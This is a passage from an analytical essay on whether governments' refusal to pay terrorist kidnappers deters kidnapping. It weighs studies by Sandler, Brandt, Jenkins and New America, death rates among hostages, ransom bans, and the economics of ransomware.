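is above zero. Suppose s is 80%, a concession is worth 50 to them, a refusal −5 and a failed attack −20. If they are sure that the government will refuse, they expect to lose 8 and don't attack. They will attack if they think the chance of a concession is above about 18%. If a refusal is worth +10 to them, as it might be to a fanatical group, they attack anyway.

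According to Sandler and Arce, a pledge never to negotiate works only if the terrorists believe it, both sides are fully informed, the terrorists gain only from concessions, and the government spends enough on protection to make attacks fail. Sandler and Arce doubt all four assumptions. Even the firmest governments have broken their pledges. The Reagan administration traded arms for three hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren held hostage at Maalot in 1974.

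Such exceptions matter because terrorists may pay more attention to a government's record than to its announcements. In a model by Sandler, Tschirhart and Cauley (1983), which Sandler and Arce mention, terrorists use governments' past concessions to estimate what they will get. Such terrorists respond to the average of a single government's past concessions. Because a government decides for all its citizens, it could solve their collective-action problem, but only if kidnappers can tell its citizens from those of other countries and care about the difference.

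Terrorists seem to respond to their chances of success. After airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists switched from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping people. This also shows that making one kind of hostage-taking harder can lead to more of another.

### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The strongest evidence that kidnappers respond to refusal comes from Brandt, George and Sandler's *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016). They studied political kidnappings between 1978 and 2013, using a statistical model in which the underlying rate of kidnapping can jump. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, which say they never pay; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

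Concessions to terrorists led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group. Over the whole period from 1978, the increase was 26% to 57%. Sandler told Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, that terrorists take about one more hostage for each one a government gets back by giving in. A government that pays for one hostage and then refuses to pay for the next has therefore paid a ransom and still has a hostage in captivity.

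The 87% figure is an estimate of the increase in kidnappings that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided by mostly refusing. If conceding would have led to 187 kidnappings for every 100 that happened, refusing prevented 87 of the 187, or a little under half. Terrorists would then be partly responsive to refusal, enough to make it the better policy for Selten's family but nowhere near enough for the mayor.

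There are reasons to be careful with these estimates. The second and third groups overlap, so their results don't confirm each other independently. The groups also differed less in what they did than in what they said. The brief history of American hostage policy by Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, gives the share of cases that ended in concessions:

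| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, terrorists holding Americans won concessions more often than those holding citizens of the countries that reportedly pay. Some of these concessions came from other governments. Many European governments deny paying ransoms that newspapers say they paid, so the true gap after 2001 may be wider than the table shows.

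Jenkins thinks the results are robust but wants a closer look at other factors that may have affected the kidnappings. Several of al-Qaeda's kidnappings after 2001, for example, took place in former French North Africa, where there were more Europeans to kidnap than Americans. If a group that takes hostages for ransom expands in such a region, both kidnappings of Europeans and payments for them will rise, even if the payments didn't cause the later kidnappings.

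*Negotiating with Terrorists* (2019) used a larger sample of 1,435 hostage events in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. It found that the share of events in which terrorists negotiated successfully had a nonlinear effect on later terrorism, so an increase from 10% to 20% need not matter as much as one from 50% to 60%. Terrorists with a threshold, like the 18% in the example above, could produce this pattern, but so could many other things. The study measured the general intensity of terrorism, so it tests less directly whether paying kidnappers leads to more kidnapping.

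### The American record

The United States has refused concessions to terrorists since 1973, when members of Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. The policy began with President Nixon's answer to a question about their demands at a press conference. He said that his government would not give in to blackmail. The hostage-takers heard the news and killed the diplomats a few hours later.

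Jenkins looked for signs that this policy had deterred anyone. The Global Terrorism Database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016:

| Period | Americans kidnapped |
|---|---|
| 1970–1979 | 78 |
| 1980–1989 | 66 |
| 1990–1999 (1993 missing) | 118 |
| 2000–2009 | 48 |
| 2010–2016 | 46 |

The number of cases shows no obvious decline after 1973, though with only about eight a year, a decline would be hard to detect. Jenkins argues that kidnappers may not know about the policy, may not believe it, or may not care. In at least 118 of the cases the kidnappers are unidentified, and most of these kidnappers appear to have been criminals after cash, who don't care whether the American government or the victim's employer pays.

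American families and companies have always been free to pay, and other governments have often made concessions to get American hostages released. A kidnapper who takes an American therefore has a fair chance of getting something, whatever the president says, which makes the American record a poor test of refusal.

Jenkins and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, had already compared several countries in the 1970s. Brazil gave in, releasing 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one in 1970. Uruguay refused to release any, but its guerrillas went on kidnapping people, often for publicity and without making demands. By the middle of the decade kidnappings had declined in both countries. Both governments had brutally crushed the groups responsible, and Jenkins thinks this mattered far more than how they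 had negotiated. He likewise concludes that in other places kidnapping declines when the police catch kidnappers and the courts punish them, even if families routinely pay, as in the United States.

Destroying a kidnapping group can make any policy look successful. If a government refuses concessions and destroys the group in the same year, kidnappings will fall whether or not the refusal deterred anyone.

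Jenkins finds the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it, though he admits that his basis for this judgement is weak. For a government choosing a policy, however, both kinds of evidence bear on whether it would suffer more kidnappings by conceding or by refusing. If conceding would bring more, that counts in favour of refusing, even if the number never fell after the government announced its policy, because refusal might have prevented a rise.

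### Whom the kidnappers take

Several studies have found no sign that kidnappers prefer victims whose governments pay ransoms. For New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, Mellon, Bergen and Sterman examined 1,185 cases of Westerners held hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016. The largest groups were Americans (225), Italians (148), French citizens (143) and Britons (137). The researchers found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens became hostages, and concluded that kidnappers mainly take advantage of general instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

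Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reached a similar conclusion about jihadist kidnappings between 2001 and 2015. According to Jenkins, they found that these groups usually take whoever is in the wrong place at the wrong time. France, which newspapers often accuse of paying ransoms, had seen no noticeable increase in kidnappings.

A few large incidents can distort such totals. Two incidents involving 77 Turks put Turkey at the top of Loertscher and Milton's list, and a single kidnapping of 22 people in Niger raised Italy's place. More importantly, the totals don't account for how many people from each country were at risk. Suppose 10,000 Americans and 2,000 French citizens work in a region, and kidnappers take ten of each every year. The two countries would have the same total, but each French worker would face five times the risk. Britons and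 Americans may rank high on these lists simply because so many of them are abroad.

Even if kidnappers do ignore nationality, they could still respond to refusal. A gang might seize any Westerner it can find and ask for a passport afterwards. Suppose each kidnapping costs the gang $200,000, and it gets $2 million for a hostage whose government pays and nothing for anyone else. If 30% of Westerners in the area come from countries that refuse, the gang makes an average of $1.2 million per kidnapping. If a country that accounts for another 10% stops paying, the average falls to $1 million. The gang carries on, and that country's citizens are in as much danger as before. But once countries that account for more than 90% of Westerners refuse, kidnapping no longer pays and everyone is safer.

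This gang would produce what New America found, even though universal refusal would put it out of business. So the lack of a link between nationality and risk is evidence against kidnappers responding to each country's own policy, but much weaker evidence against their responding to what Westerners do on average. If they do respond to the average, governments face the same collective-action problem as the mayors, and a country that pays endangers other countries' citizens as well as its own.

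Brandt and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with this gang's behavior, because they link concessions by each group of countries to later kidnappings of those countries' citizens. Perhaps only some kidnappers check nationalities. Criminals in some countries sell their captives to terrorist groups, and they have a reason to look for French victims if those groups pay more for them.

There is better evidence that kidnappers choose between kinds of victim they can easily tell apart. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, guerrillas turned from officials to company executives, whose employers paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Officials benefited from the refusal, but Jenkins describes the result as diversion more than deterrence.

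### What happens to the captives

The effect of refusal on people already held hostage is much easier to see. According to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in three Britons and one in four Americans. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists killed 47% of their American hostages, 32% of the Britons and 12% of other Westerners.

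Refusal is probably not the only reason for this. These groups were fighting wars against the United States and Britain, and wanted revenge. Other kidnappers killed only 6% of their British hostages, though in some of those cases families or employers may have paid. France is a useful comparison because many jihadists hate it too, yet they released far more of its citizens. New America also reports that more French hostages died after France tried to move towards a no-concessions policy in 2010. A change within one country is better evidence than a comparison between enemies and bystanders, but this one involves few hostages and a short period.

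Taken at face value, the figures allow a rough test of whether refusal saves lives. Suppose that terrorists take 100 Americans under a policy of refusal and would take 187 under a policy of conceding, the largest effect that Brandt and colleagues found. If they kill 47% of the first group, 47 people die. If they kill 12% of the second group, the rate for other Westerners whose governments conceded, about 22 die. More than twice as many Americans would then die under refusal. But if the terrorists hated Americans so much that they would kill over a quarter of them even when they could get a ransom, refusal would save lives overall. The two rates come from different sets of kidnappings, so the result is only tentative. Still, the example shows that a policy can deter nearly half of all kidnappings and yet lead to more deaths among the country's own citizens.

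This calculation also leaves out what terrorists do with the money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of rifles it would buy. This matters more for some groups than for others. Ransoms supplied no more than an estimated 4% of Islamic State's income in 2014, but they were a principal source of funds for al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen.

Captors may also profit by killing hostages whose governments refuse. Jenkins notes that a group holding people of several nationalities may kill an American to pressure the other governments. The American then serves the same purpose as the defendant who turns down every plea deal. Selten's model excludes this possibility because his kidnapper has only one hostage and no later families to frighten. In practice, a refusal can help the threatener if enough other targets are still willing to pay.

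### Banning ransoms

Italy and Colombia both banned ransom payments for a time, but Jenkins reports that neither ban had much apparent effect. A ban is meant to solve a collective-action problem, so that no family has to hold out alone. Jenkins says it might fail because families may negotiate in secret, and because few people would want to see a court punish parents for trying to save their child. If enough families go on paying, kidnappers have no reason to stop, and the families who obey the law give up their best chance of getting a relative back.

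A ban faces a similar difficulty with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Attackers often break in before they know whether the victim will pay, so they have to rely on how likely victims are to pay on average. Nearly all their spending and effort comes before the demand, and they can carry out the threat simply by keeping the key to themselves.

Suppose an attack costs a gang $2,000 and a victim who pays gives it $100,000. Attacks are profitable as long as more than 2% of victims pay. If that share fell from 30% to 5%, the gang would lose five-sixths of its ransom income, but attacks would still be profitable. One firm's refusal among 10,000 victims would change the share by a hundredth of a percentage point. So a fall in the share of victims who pay does not by itself mean that refusal is preventing attacks.

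It would also matter a great deal whom a ban covered. Suppose a state forbids only its hospitals, schools and councils to pay, and these make up a fifth of the gang's victims. If they all obey and used to pay as often as everyone else, the share of victims who pay falls from 30% to 24%. A gang that attacks any computer with a known weakness will keep attacking the public bodies, which will be worse off because they can no longer buy back their files. If the gang checks whom it is attacking, it will leave the public bodies alone but may turn to private firms instead.

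To find out which of these had happened, researchers would have to count attacks on public bodies before and after the ban, and compare them with attacks on private firms in the same state and on public bodies in states without a ban. Ransom payment figures would not be enough, because payments would fall in both cases. Even the number of reported attacks could mislead, because a council that had paid illegally would have a strong reason to hide the attack.
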